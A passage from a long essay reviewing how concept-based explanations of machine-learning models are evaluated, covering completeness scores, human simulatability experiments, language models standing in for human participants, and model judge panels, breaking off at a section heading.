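completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (model's accuracy − chance)

If a film-review classifier is right 90% of the time, predictions from its concept scores alone are right 80% of the time, and chance is 50%, completeness is (80 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 75%. Leakage can inflate this number. Adding concepts also tends to raise it, so a developer who cares only about completeness will prefer a long list, which people may be unable to use.

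In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how many concepts people can handle in an explanation of a model that recognises scenes in photographs. Of the 125 people they recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, some saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts for each of four possible scenes. These participants ticked the concepts they could see in a photograph, a program added up the weights of those concepts for each scene, and the participants then guessed which scene the model had chosen. Another group saw ten example photographs per scene instead of concepts.

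| Explanation | Concepts in the photograph that people recognised | Model's answer predicted correctly | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example photographs | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

For the concept groups, the third column shows how often the model had chosen the scene with the highest total based on people's ticks. The researchers had selected photographs for which ticking the concepts correctly would always identify the model's choice. All the errors therefore came from people missing concepts or seeing ones that weren't there. Even with eight concepts, the concept groups did barely better than people who had only seen examples.

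When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked participants about the trade-off between simplicity and correctness, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. The researchers recommend a limit of 32, which is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the study doesn't show that understanding drops sharply beyond it. Accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts, and nobody was tested with 64. Ticking boxes for a photograph is also different from reading a ranked list of reasons for a piece of text.

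Steerling-8B's limit of 32 labelled concepts happens to match this recommendation, but the limit applies to each token separately. Madsen and colleagues explain a passage by adding up each concept's contributions across all the passage's tokens. Different tokens may activate different concepts, so the full explanation may include more than 32. A reader would probably see only the top few. If the labelled concepts supplied 17% of the output, as in the earlier example, and the five largest made up half of that, a list of those five would cover about 8% of the output.

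### Concepts that are harder than the answer

Ramaswamy and colleagues also questioned whether image models could be using the concepts used to explain them. If a model recognises a bathroom by first recognising a bathtub, bathtubs should be easier to recognise than bathrooms. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the features of an image network and scored them with normalised average precision, which is higher when the correct photographs are ranked first and adjusts for some things being rarer than others.

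The typical concept scored 7.6%, compared with 37.5% for the typical scene. The gap was larger for photographs of birds, at 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five concepts that one method used to explain it scored between 9.6% ("screen door") and 39.9% ("toilet").

This result is a warning sign. It makes it less plausible that the model identifies bathrooms by detecting bathtubs, but doesn't rule it out, because several unreliable clues can add up to a reliable answer, and a model could represent a concept in a way that a simple classifier misses. Developers of text models could run the same check by comparing how accurately a model detects "disappointment" with how accurately it classifies the whole review.

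### The same model with different explanations

The choice of data can change an explanation even when the model stays the same. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one scene classifier twice, using two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. The main concepts for a hockey arena included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" with ADE20k, but were "plaything" and "road" with Pascal.

A method that labels individual neurons was applied with two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal, and gave very different names to 60 of the 123 neurons it labelled with both. For example, it called one neuron "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Concept activation vectors also differed between the two collections. For 32 concepts that classifiers could detect well in both, the average cosine similarity between the two directions for the same concept was below 0.1, where 1 would mean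 identical directions.

This is partly because the collections differ in content. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal photographs but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using data that resembles what the model was trained on.

Steerling-8B follows this advice more closely than most systems because Guide Labs built its concept library from a sample of the same kinds of text that it used for training. Madsen and colleagues also argue that fixing the library in advance makes explanations more stable, since every model trained with it has to use the same list. Two training runs then can't produce different concepts, such as "grandstand" and "plaything", simply because their vocabularies differ. But the amount attributed to each concept can still vary. Two models trained with the same library could write the same sentence, and the explanation for one could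 attribute it mainly to "football" while the explanation for the other attributes it mainly to unlabelled concepts.

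## Whether concept explanations help people predict a model

The first four premises, recognition, content, use and coverage, concern the model and its labels, while the fifth, prediction, concerns people. It holds that people who have studied concept explanations should predict the model's outputs better than people who have seen only the outputs. Researchers have tested many kinds of explanation this way, mostly ones that highlight words or parts of an image, but they have rarely tested concept explanations. There seems to be only one such test for models that process text.

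### How the experiment works

In Poché and colleagues' version of the experiment, people first learn what the task is, for example that a classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative. At this point they may also get a global explanation, such as a list of the concepts that matter most for each verdict. They then study some reviews together with the classifier's verdicts, and only one of the two groups also sees a concept explanation of each verdict. Finally, everyone predicts the classifier's verdicts on new reviews without any explanations.

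The last phase leaves explanations out because they would give away the answer. A person who reads "disappointment contributed −2.0" can tell that the prediction is negative without knowing anything about the classifier. Without explanations, people have to rely on something general they learned earlier about the classifier, such as that it counts the word "Iran" against a film.

The score is simply

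accuracy = predictions that match the model's output / all predictions

A prediction counts as right if it matches the model's verdict, even when the model is wrong about the review. Suppose people who studied explanations correctly predict an average of 15 verdicts on 20 new reviews, compared with 12 for people who didn't. The accuracies are 75% and 60%, so the gain is 15 percentage points. Colin and colleagues divide the two accuracies instead of subtracting them and call the result *Utility*. Here it is 75 / 60 = 1.25, and any value above 1 means the explanations helped.

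Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguish two versions of the test. In *forward simulation*, people predict the model's output on new inputs, as above. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for an edited version of that input, as in the earlier question about replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii". Here they can keep the explanation in front of them while predicting, because it concerns the original input, not the edited one.

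### Text classifiers without concepts

Hase and Bansal ran both versions with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified sentences from film reviews. The other used *tabular* data, such as people's age and job, to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. For the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same outputs again.

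None of the five kinds of explanation used concepts. LIME lists a few words or other features with weights, which it gets by fitting a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour near one input. Anchor gives a rule, such as a word whose presence nearly always keeps the prediction the same. The prototype method shows a similar training example, the decision boundary method shows step-by-step edits that change the prediction, and the composite combines all four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, first by type of data and then by type of test:

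| Explanation | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |
| *Accuracy before explanations* | *62.7%* | *70.7%* | *69.7%* | *63.1%* |

Only the two figures in bold are statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, we would expect about one to be significant by chance, although the comparisons overlap because the same answers appear in both halves of the table. The margins of error are wide, roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so the study can't rule out a useful effect for most of the methods, but there is no clear evidence that any of them helped with text.

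In one of the failures, the model classified a sentence about a "bittersweet film" as positive. It classified the sentence as negative after an edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor had given "bittersweet" as the condition for the positive classification, but that rule doesn't apply to sentences without the word. LIME gave every word it listed a tiny weight, which suggested that no small edit would matter. After seeing explanations, students gave 7 correct answers out of 13. A concept explanation could fail in the same way, as the "Hawaii" example showed.

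The students also complained that they couldn't remember what they had learned by the time they had to make predictions. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) dealt with this by giving people one test example after every two training examples. The 173 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, studied classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. In the training examples, participants guessed the verdict and then edited the review to make the classifier less confident in it. The verdict, the confidence and any explanation changed as they typed. They made about 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the classifier respond to some 225 texts. In the test examples, they did the same without explanations.

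These are the results for a classifier based on BERT. The last two columns cover only the test examples:

| Explanation during training | Verdicts guessed correctly | Verdicts changed by editing | Reduction in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Word weights from a simpler model | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
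| The same weights and 40 cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

No explanation clearly improved people's guesses about BERT's verdicts, even after much practice. But a list of cue words more than doubled the share of verdicts that people managed to change. To find these words, Arora and colleagues trained a simple word-counting model to imitate BERT, then listed the 20 words that counted most towards "genuine" and the 20 most towards "fake".

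Arora and colleagues suggest that people may learn a few links between words and verdicts without grasping how everything in a review combines, which would be enough to push a verdict in one direction but not to predict it. A study that measures only people's guesses could therefore miss something useful they have learned. Their study didn't include concept explanations, but the cue words are a global explanation in readable terms, and they worked better than highlights that explained one review at a time. A list of a classifier's most important concepts might help people similarly.

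### Image models, and the first tests of concepts

Colin and colleagues found larger effects with images. Each of their 1,150 participants saw one kind of explanation or none. This avoids a weakness they point out in earlier work, where the same people predicted first without explanations and then with them, and might have improved through practice. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers on seven new ones. While predicting, they could look back at the images they had studied but saw no explanations.

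One model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. By the last round, people who had seen heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that mattered most, predicted this model with 84.1% accuracy. People without explanations reached 62.9%. Grad-CAM's Utility over all three rounds was 1.34. For a model that classified leaves by features most people wouldn't notice, the best methods had a Utility of 1.13. For a model that often confused red foxes with kit foxes, none of the six methods helped people predict better than they did without an explanation.

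Another group saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the image independently of the model. The Utility of these heatmaps was 0.95 for the huskies, 1.02 for the leaves and 0.94 for the foxes. Having something extra to look at therefore doesn't explain the gains.

All six methods were attributions, which show which parts of an image affect a model's output. Colin and colleagues argue that the fox images show why this isn't always enough. If a heatmap highlights the ears of both species, people still don't know whether the model relies on their shape, size or colour. In support, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Standard measures of faithfulness, by contrast, didn't predict which heatmaps would help people.

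If this diagnosis is right, concept explanations should do better, because they are meant to show what the model has found as well as where. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) tested this by repeating the experiment with two methods that discover concepts, their own CRAFT and the older ACE. For the huskies and the leaves, CRAFT scored higher than ACE and every attribution method. It still outperformed ACE when people saw only the model's general concepts, without maps of where each concept appeared in an image. This is the best evidence so far that concept explanations can teach people something about a model that they can apply to new inputs.

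But CRAFT didn't help with the foxes either, where concepts should have helped most clearly if the argument for them is right. The missing "what" may not have been the main problem, or CRAFT's concepts may not have supplied it. CRAFT also presents a concept as a set of image patches instead of a word, so the results support showing people examples of a concept but don't test whether labels such as "sport" help.

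CRAFT's success is also a reason not to substitute faithfulness scores for tests with people. CRAFT came only fifth of seven in Kumar and Ahuja's ranking, described earlier. That test used a different network and added up the importances in a way CRAFT wasn't designed for, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Other tests of concept explanations on images have been less encouraging. In the experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues described earlier, people with concept explanations did barely better than people who saw only example photographs. Colin and colleagues mention a study in which people tried to identify the features that biased a model trained on artificial images. They did no better with concept explanations or edited examples than with no explanation.

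### The one test on text

Fel and colleagues had already applied simulatability to concept explanations with images when Poché and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that they knew of no work that had done so. The test by Poché and colleagues used language models in place of people, as did a re-run of it in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026).

Four months later, Sun and colleagues published a test with people as part of their work on ECO-Concept, the text classifier whose concepts GPT-4o helps to make easier to describe. They recruited 24 people and used 20 beer reviews, which the classifiers sorted into positive and negative, and 20 news articles, which they sorted into four topics. People also rated how confident they were:

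| Explanation | Beer: accuracy | Beer: confidence | News: accuracy | News: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 4.52 | 70.8% | 4.44 |
| Concept-Shap | 83.3% | 4.22 | 78.3% | 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 4.28 | 78.3% | 4.23 |
| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 4.13 | 83.3% | 4.50 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 4.45 | 86.7% | 4.55 |

ECO-Concept's explanations raised accuracy by 16 to 18 points, which would be impressive if people had learned to predict the classifier. Its lead over the other methods is less impressive. Three people answered each question, and each method's accuracy was calculated from about 60 answers, so ECO-Concept beat Cockatiel by roughly one answer on the beer data and two on the news data.

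The larger problem is that people could see the explanation of each text while predicting the output for it. The explanation showed how much each concept contributed to each class, and ECO-Concept chooses the class with the highest total. If a beer review's explanation lists "pleasant aroma" at +0.6 and "too bitter" at −0.2, anyone can work out that the output is positive, and could do so just as well if the labels were "concept 4" and "concept 11". High accuracy therefore shows that people could read the explanations, not that they could predict the classifier's output on a new review.

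The comparison with no explanation has another weakness. All participants first classified the texts without explanations, then saw the same texts with explanations and predicted the model's output. Some of the gain may come from reading each text twice, or from switching from classifying the text to predicting the model's output.

People seem able to use concept explanations to work out what a text classifier has just decided, but it is still unknown whether the explanations help them predict its next decision. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether people can do either with models that write text, such as Steerling-8B and CoCoMix.

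*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues) reports a "prediction accuracy" of 70% for its image concepts, compared with 43% for ACE. That term can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the study measured whether people recognise a concept. The 41 participants matched a highlighted part of an image to one of five groups of example patches, and none of them predicted what the model would do.

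### Good scores without understanding

People can predict an accurate model well just by giving the right answer themselves. Sun and colleagues chose texts on which every classifier was 80 to 90% accurate, so a reader who judged every beer review correctly would have scored 80 to 90% without any explanation. Each classifier was wrong about only two to four of the 20 texts in each set, and those texts best show whether people have learned how the classifier's judgments differ from their own.

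Hase and Bansal prevented this by making the model wrong on half of the inputs in the forward test, so that always giving the right answer scores only 50%. Colin and colleagues did the same for the huskies and the foxes. Arora and colleagues instead chose a task that people are bad at. Unaided, people correctly tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones only about 60% of the time, so their own opinion is little help in predicting a classifier that is right 90% of the time.

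Explanations are especially at risk of giving away the output when a language model writes them. *INTERROLANG* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that answers people's questions about text classifiers, including one that detects hate speech. It offers highlighted words, edited examples and written reasons, but no concept explanations. People predicted the classifiers' hidden outputs more reliably after a dialogue than after a single explanation, and written reasons were among the most helpful answers. But the model that writes the reasons is given the classifier's output in its prompt. If it replies that a post "includes multiple instances of insults", the reader can infer the output, even though the model has no information about how the classifier reached it.

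People can fail to predict a model's output even when the explanation contains the answer. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested heatmaps and example-based explanations of image models on 950 people, again without concept explanations. One of the models, BagNet, makes a heatmap for each class and picks the class whose heatmap has the highest total. Participants saw four heatmaps of a bird photograph and had to say which class the model had picked. They could in principle have worked out the answer from the colours, but they were right 50% of the time when the model had identified the bird correctly and 30% when it hadn't. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

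Asking people how confident they are can't replace testing their predictions. In another part of the HIVE study, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM, they accepted 72% of the correct bird identifications and 67% of the incorrect ones. The study had no comparison group without explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations contributed to this trust, but they did little to help people spot mistakes. Participants rated their own understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and lowered this to 3.5 when they learned how they had done.

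Ratings of the explanations are just as unreliable. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did". For text, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so there may be no relationship. In the study by Sun and colleagues, every method made people more accurate on beer reviews but less confident.

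### When the output is free text

All these studies used models that choose from a short list of answers. A chatbot can write almost anything, so to measure how well people understand one, researchers have to ask about something narrower than its exact words. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and the most likely token has a probability of 80% at every step. Even a person who knew all these probabilities and wrote down the most likely answer would match the chatbot's actual answer only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰).

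In the narrowest test, people predict a single token. For example, they could say whether the model gives a higher probability to "goal" or "train" after "The fans waited for a late". This fits explanations like those of Steerling-8B, which divide up the score of one token at a time. However, few users care about single tokens, and in many sentences the choice is obvious to anyone who speaks the language.

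Researchers can also use follow-up questions with short answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a test in which people see a question and a language model's answer, then predict the model's answers to related questions, with and without its explanation. The instructions are to predict the answer of "the robot" rather than give their own. The same format would work for concept explanations. Suppose a chatbot advises a parent against a film, and "violence" contributes most to its answer. People could predict whether it would still advise against the film if the description left out the fight scenes.

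For longer answers, people can predict a property of the text, such as whether it will mention a price, recommend a product or refuse the request. A chatbot may answer the same prompt differently each time, so it makes sense to collect several answers and ask people to predict what proportion will have the property. If seven out of ten answers mention football, a person who predicted six is off by 0.1. Each group's average error then replaces its accuracy, and the gain is how much explanations reduce that error.

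Property questions also work for interventions. For example, people could predict whether a model will write about phones if researchers amplify its "Phone related" concept. In the earlier CoCoMix example, people who trusted that label would have predicted wrongly.

A good score shows only that people can predict the property tested. People who can predict that a chatbot will bring up football may not be able to predict whether its advice will be good. The property also has to vary across the test. If a chatbot refuses only 2% of the requests, a person who always predicts that it will answer is right 98% of the time, with or without explanations.

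## Language models standing in for people in these tests

Testing people is slow and expensive, so some researchers now give the same experiments to language models. Poché and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, take 24,560 versions of their test of concept explanations. Each version required 20 predictions, and the total of nearly half a million cost about $7. With one person per version, the study would have needed about a thousand times as many participants as the 24 who tested ECO-Concept.

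These simulators predict a classifier's outputs on new texts, while those in the tests of labels predict a concept's activations. Their scores are informative about people only if people and language models respond to explanations similarly.

### Do simulators respond as people do?

Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, tested whether language models can stand in for people by repeating a study by Celar and Byrne with seven models. In the original, people saw an app's decisions, such as whether a driver was over the alcohol limit, along with one of two kinds of explanation. They rated the explanations, predicted the app's decisions in new cases and said how confident they were. The two best language models reproduced six of the study's nine statistical results. All seven did best on the predictions and worst on confidence. Poché and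 colleagues cite this as evidence of high correlations with human performance, which is too strong a description of six matches out of nine in a single study.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) measured agreement on individual answers. People read a question with a language model's answer and written explanation, then inferred how the model would answer a related question. In one example, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because few people there eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite.

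The researchers compared people's inferences with one another and with those of GPT-3 and GPT-4, using Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 75% of questions where chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.5. These were the results:

| Task the model was explaining | Two people | Person and GPT-4 | Person and GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
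| Answering factual questions | 0.504 | 0.486 | 0.339 |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 0.265 | 0.296 | 0.058 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as much as people agreed with each other, though agreement on the second task was not very high. The instructions also made the job easier to automate, because they asked people to decide whether the explanation logically implied an answer. This tests careful reading more than the ability to learn how a model behaves.

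*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, November 2026) is the broadest comparison. It adapted five human studies of explanations, with 14 language models taking the participants' place, and checked whether the same explanations did best. The rank correlation averaged 0.65, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship, and ranged from 0.31 for the weakest model to 0.88 for the best. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because three of the studies compared only three conditions, and a random order of three conditions scores at least 0.5 half the time.

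In the most relevant of the five studies, a teaching study, people learned a rule from explained examples and applied it to new cases. Eight of the 14 models ranked the three conditions in the same order as people did, compared with about two expected by chance.

Kenny and colleagues also work out when a simulator will preserve the human order. It can be wrong about people's accuracy, as long as it is wrong by a similar amount for each explanation. Suppose it scores 10 points higher than people with explanation A and 14 points higher with explanation B:

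| People with A | People with B | Simulator with A | Simulator with B | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 60% | 85% | 74% | Yes |
| 62% | 60% | 72% | 74% | No |

The simulator's errors differ by 4 points, which is enough to change the order of human results that are 2 points apart, but not of results that are 15 points apart. Consistent with this, across 26 comparisons, more of the models reproduced the human order when the gap between people's results was larger.

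In one text task, the language models had to name a person's profession from a short biography. The researchers left this task out of their main results because the models did it so well unaided that explanations could help only a little.

None of these studies tested concept explanations. Even so, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the correlation between simulatability and people's evaluations of explanations as established, and uses a trained model's scores to approximate how useful explanations are to people.

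### How ConSim works

Poché and colleagues, who call their method ConSim, divide a concept explanation into three parts: the *concept space*, a set of directions in the classifier's hidden state; the *importance* of each concept for an output; and the *interpretation*, the words that describe each concept to a reader. Most automatic scores evaluate only the concept space, but a failure in any of the three parts can lower a simulator's accuracy.

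The researchers looked for directions in the hidden state just before the classifier's final layer. For a single text, they calculated a concept's importance by multiplying its strength by a gradient. For a whole class, they used the concept's highest importance in any training text the classifier assigned to that class, so one unusual text can make a concept look important. To interpret a concept, they showed either the words that activated it most strongly or a label proposed by OpenAI's o1 model.

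They used two datasets of film reviews, one of tweets sorted by emotion, and one of biographies sorted into ten occupations. The biographies come from the same collection as the task that Kenny and colleagues left out. The five classifiers were DistilBERT, T5, Llama-3-8B, and altered versions of DistilBERT and T5 whose hidden states contained no negative numbers.

A typical prompt begins with the task and a list of concepts. In one prompt about biographies, concept 4 is "attorneys, attorney, lawyers, lawyer, counsel", with a plus sign for the occupation "attorney". Two plus signs would mark a very important concept, and minus signs would mark one that counts against an occupation. Much of the list is as easy to guess from the task as concept 4, but one of the two concepts for "dentist" is much harder to guess: "patel, bangalore, delhi, nagar, india". That concept might help a reader predict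 which Indian doctors the classifier will mistake for dentists.

The simulator then receives 20 example biographies and predicts the classifier's labels for 20 new ones, following the same steps as a human participant. The classifier had misclassified half of the 40 biographies. Some prompts leave out the examples or some or all of the explanations, and others replace the class names with codes, such as "Class_0" for "surgeon".

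### Which methods came out ahead

A score from a task with ten occupations can't be compared directly with one from a task with two kinds of review, so Poché and colleagues compared methods only when everything else was the same. They treated each comparison as a vote. If a simulator predicted 15 verdicts correctly with one method and 14 with another, the first method won that vote. They then ranked the methods by how many others each beat in at least half the votes. The ranking ignores margins, so a win by 15 to 14 counts as much as one by 15 to 5.

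| Method | What its directions are | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | Parts that are only ever added, never subtracted | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large stock, with few active at once | 2 (tied) |
| Independent component analysis | Directions whose strengths are statistically independent | 2 (tied) |
| Single neurons | The entries of the hidden state | 4 |
| No explanation | – | 5 |
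| Principal component analysis | Perpendicular directions that capture the most variation | 6 |
| Singular value decomposition | Much the same, without subtracting the average first | 7 |

Non-negative matrix factorisation ranked first, but it requires hidden states without negative numbers, so the researchers could run it only on the two altered classifiers. On one of these, single neurons did better. The two lowest-ranked methods did worse than giving no explanation. One of them, singular value decomposition, did well on several proxies, as mentioned earlier.

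The plain word lists ranked above o1's labels. This is some evidence against showing people a short label for each concept, as some developers do. But o1 wrote its labels without seeing what activated the concepts, so better labels might have ranked higher.

Explanations clearly improved the simulator's accuracy with the class names hidden, but made no statistically reliable difference when it saw the real names. Poché and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini classified the texts itself when it could see the names. Explaining individual verdicts didn't seem to add anything once the simulator had the general list of concepts.

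Two Gemini models from Google produced similar rankings on a smaller set of experiments, with non-negative matrix factorisation first each time, so the ranking is less likely to reflect a quirk of GPT-4o-mini. But all three simulators could differ from people in the same ways, and the researchers acknowledge that there is "no actual proof" that people would rank the methods the same way.

### Good predictions without any explanation

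In September 2026, a team including two of ConSim's developers repeated the experiment with new classifiers, six datasets and four newer simulators of up to 15 billion parameters. They used a variant of non-negative matrix factorisation that allows negative hidden states. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports broadly the same order as before, except that the sparse autoencoder now came first.

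With real class names, concept explanations raised the accuracy of three simulators by only about one to three percentage points. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, was less accurate with explanations in most versions of the prompt. Word highlights and written reasons helped less than concepts.

The researchers then looked at simulators that received only the task and the class names. These simulators had no examples of the classifier's verdicts and no explanations, so they knew nothing about the classifier. They still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Because the classifier was right about half of the texts and wrong about the other half,

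score = 0.5 × share of right outputs matched + 0.5 × share of wrong outputs matched

A simulator that always gives the correct answer therefore scores only 0.5. To reach 0.7, a simulator that matches every right output must also match 40% of the wrong ones, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. If it matches only 90% of the right outputs, it must match 50% of the wrong ones.

A simulator can predict errors of a classifier it has never seen, probably because some texts mislead both of them. For example, the biography of a surgeon who runs a university department might look like a professor's to any reader. So choosing texts that the classifier gets wrong half the time, as Hase and Bansal did in their tests with people, doesn't remove the advantage of a reader who just classifies the texts without trying to predict the classifier.

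On IMDB film reviews, each simulator matched the correct sentiment more than 90% of the time when given only the class names. With or without explanations, the simulators matched the classifier's prediction only 45 to 53% of the time. Adding examples or explanations changed few of the simulators' predictions on any dataset. Explicitly telling a simulator to imitate another classifier, even where its own answer would differ, generally lowered its score.

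If a simulator isn't using the explanations, its score shouldn't depend much on which ones it gets. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, the researchers compared concepts from a sparse autoencoder with concepts from singular value decomposition. The autoencoder's main concept for "dentist" appeared as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" and similar terms. Singular value decomposition gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence both against "dentist" and for "physician". A person would probably find the autoencoder's concepts much clearer, but the simulator's average score was 0.712 with both sets.

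Explanations helped most on short online comments labelled with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance. The simulators did worse on these comments without explanations, so they had more room to improve.

### What happens when the class names are hidden

Hiding the class names was meant to stop simulators from doing the task themselves. A simulator can't answer "surgeon" if the options are "Class_0", "Class_1" and "Class_2", and without examples or explanations it can only guess. But explanations can reveal what the labels mean. If the most important concept for Class_0 appears as "surgery, surgeons, surgical", the simulator can infer that Class_0 is "surgeon" and classify the biographies itself.

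To measure this effect, the researchers invented an explanation with no information about how the classifier works. Each class has one concept, which is the name of the class, so the explanation for a verdict of "surgeon" is "surgeon". With the real names visible, this baseline scored only 0.002 higher than no explanation. With the names hidden, it beat every real method:

| Explanation, with class names hidden | Average score compared with no explanation |
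|---|---|
| Class name as the only concept | +0.138 |
| Sparse autoencoder, the best real method | +0.116 |

The sparse autoencoder's gain of almost 12 points isn't strong evidence for it, because the empty explanation gained even more. The clear gain that Poché and colleagues found with hidden names could have the same cause. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because words such as "scalpel" would still reveal the answer.

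*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* concludes that the simulators mainly relied on what they already knew about the task, but adds that the results "do not establish that explanations are unused". The explanations may have contained too little useful information to help even an attentive reader. The tests also used familiar tasks and fairly small simulators that didn't reason before answering. A stronger model might make better use of a clue like the Indian place names, or it might be even better at doing the task without the explanation.

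### A panel of models as judges

*CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to score each explanation rather than to predict anything. The explanations come from concept bottlenecks that classify photographs of birds, objects and places, and each lists up to five concepts with their contributions.

The researchers first asked people, mostly students, to compare explanations from two bottleneck models for the same photograph. Participants saw the correct class and both models' predictions, then chose the more useful explanation or called the two equally good or equally bad. Three people judged each of 900 comparisons, and all three agreed on only 31.4% of them.

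Five small language models that can process images then marked every explanation from 1 to 9, and the researchers added up the marks. They checked how often the panel's totals matched the choices of most participants:

| Comparisons included | Panel matched people | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| People preferred one explanation | 70.7% | 50% |
| The same, when all three people agreed | 83.3% | 50% |
| Ties included | 56.9% | 34.9% |

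The panel did clearly better than chance, and for clear preferences it did better than its best single member, which reached 63.3%. The real figure may be a little lower than 70.7%, because the researchers chose this panel and scale after comparing several options on the same human judgments. They rejected a simpler approach in which each model picks between two explanations. When they swapped the order, the models changed their choice in 17 to 33% of cases.

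Karadag and colleagues now use the panel to rank new bottlenecks. CaBM, which three of them helped develop, came first on both the bird and object photographs. CaBM wasn't part of the human study, so its lead is reliable only if the panel judges its explanations as people would.

Matching people's preferences doesn't show whether an explanation helps anyone predict the model, though it is a sensible goal for a tool that measures preferences. The language-model judges never have to predict what the model will do with another photograph. Like the crowd workers described earlier, they can reward concepts that sound right but that the model never used. Their instructions include "Concept Faithfulness" as a criterion, but define it as whether the weights reflect "plausible discriminative importance", which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

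People can prefer an explanation that doesn't help them predict the model's answers. Chen and colleagues found that how plausible people considered an explanation was unrelated to how well it let them infer the model's other answers. The explanation about pork in Casablanca was sensible and factually sound but led readers to the wrong prediction. Karadag and colleagues themselves caution that a high rank doesn't prove an explanation is faithful.

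### Which questions need people

A simulator can show that an explanation contains usable information about a classifier. If it predicts more of the classifier's errors with concept explanations than without them, and a list of class names doesn't produce the same gain, the information must come from the explanations. The dentist concept would make a good test. Researchers could collect biographies of Indian physicians and check whether simulators correctly predict the classifier's answer of "dentist" more often when given the explanation.

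Simulators are also good for finding faults in an experiment, such as a test in which an explanation consisting of just the class name scores best. Recruiting hundreds of people to find such a fault would be wasteful.

A failure is harder to interpret, because when explanations don't help a simulator, they may be uninformative or the simulator may have ignored them. A person who finds the task harder might pay more attention to the explanations.

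A simulator can't settle questions about people's own abilities. Its predictions may rely on D.D.S. being a dental degree when the intended reader doesn't know that. It can process hundreds of concepts without fatigue, so its results can't show a developer how many are too many for a person. Its input also includes all 20 examples when it makes its predictions, so the test can't reproduce the forgetting seen in Hase and Bansal's students. Testing whether an explanation makes people trust a model too much also requires people.

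Tests with people are also needed when methods score close together. With real class names, the sparse autoencoder beat the other concept methods in the 2026 experiments by less than two percentage points on average. The reasoning of Kenny and colleagues implies that a small difference in how people and simulators respond to two explanations could reverse a gap of that size. They recommend using simulators alongside tests with people, for example to decide which explanations to try on people first.

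## Whether concept explanations help people do a task

The sixth premise is that concept explanations help people do a task better, such as finding a model's faults, correcting its output, or recognising when not to rely on it. A fair test compares these explanations with what people would otherwise have used, such as the model's prediction alone or a search through its training data.

Researchers have to test directly whether explanations help people do a task, because people can get better at predicting a model without getting better at the task, and vice versa. In the apartment experiment described earlier, people who were better at predicting a model's prices made no better use of them. An editor who learns that the film-review classifier counts the word "Iran" against a film can report the fault, even if they can't predict most of the classifier's verdicts.

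### Corrections that use the answer key

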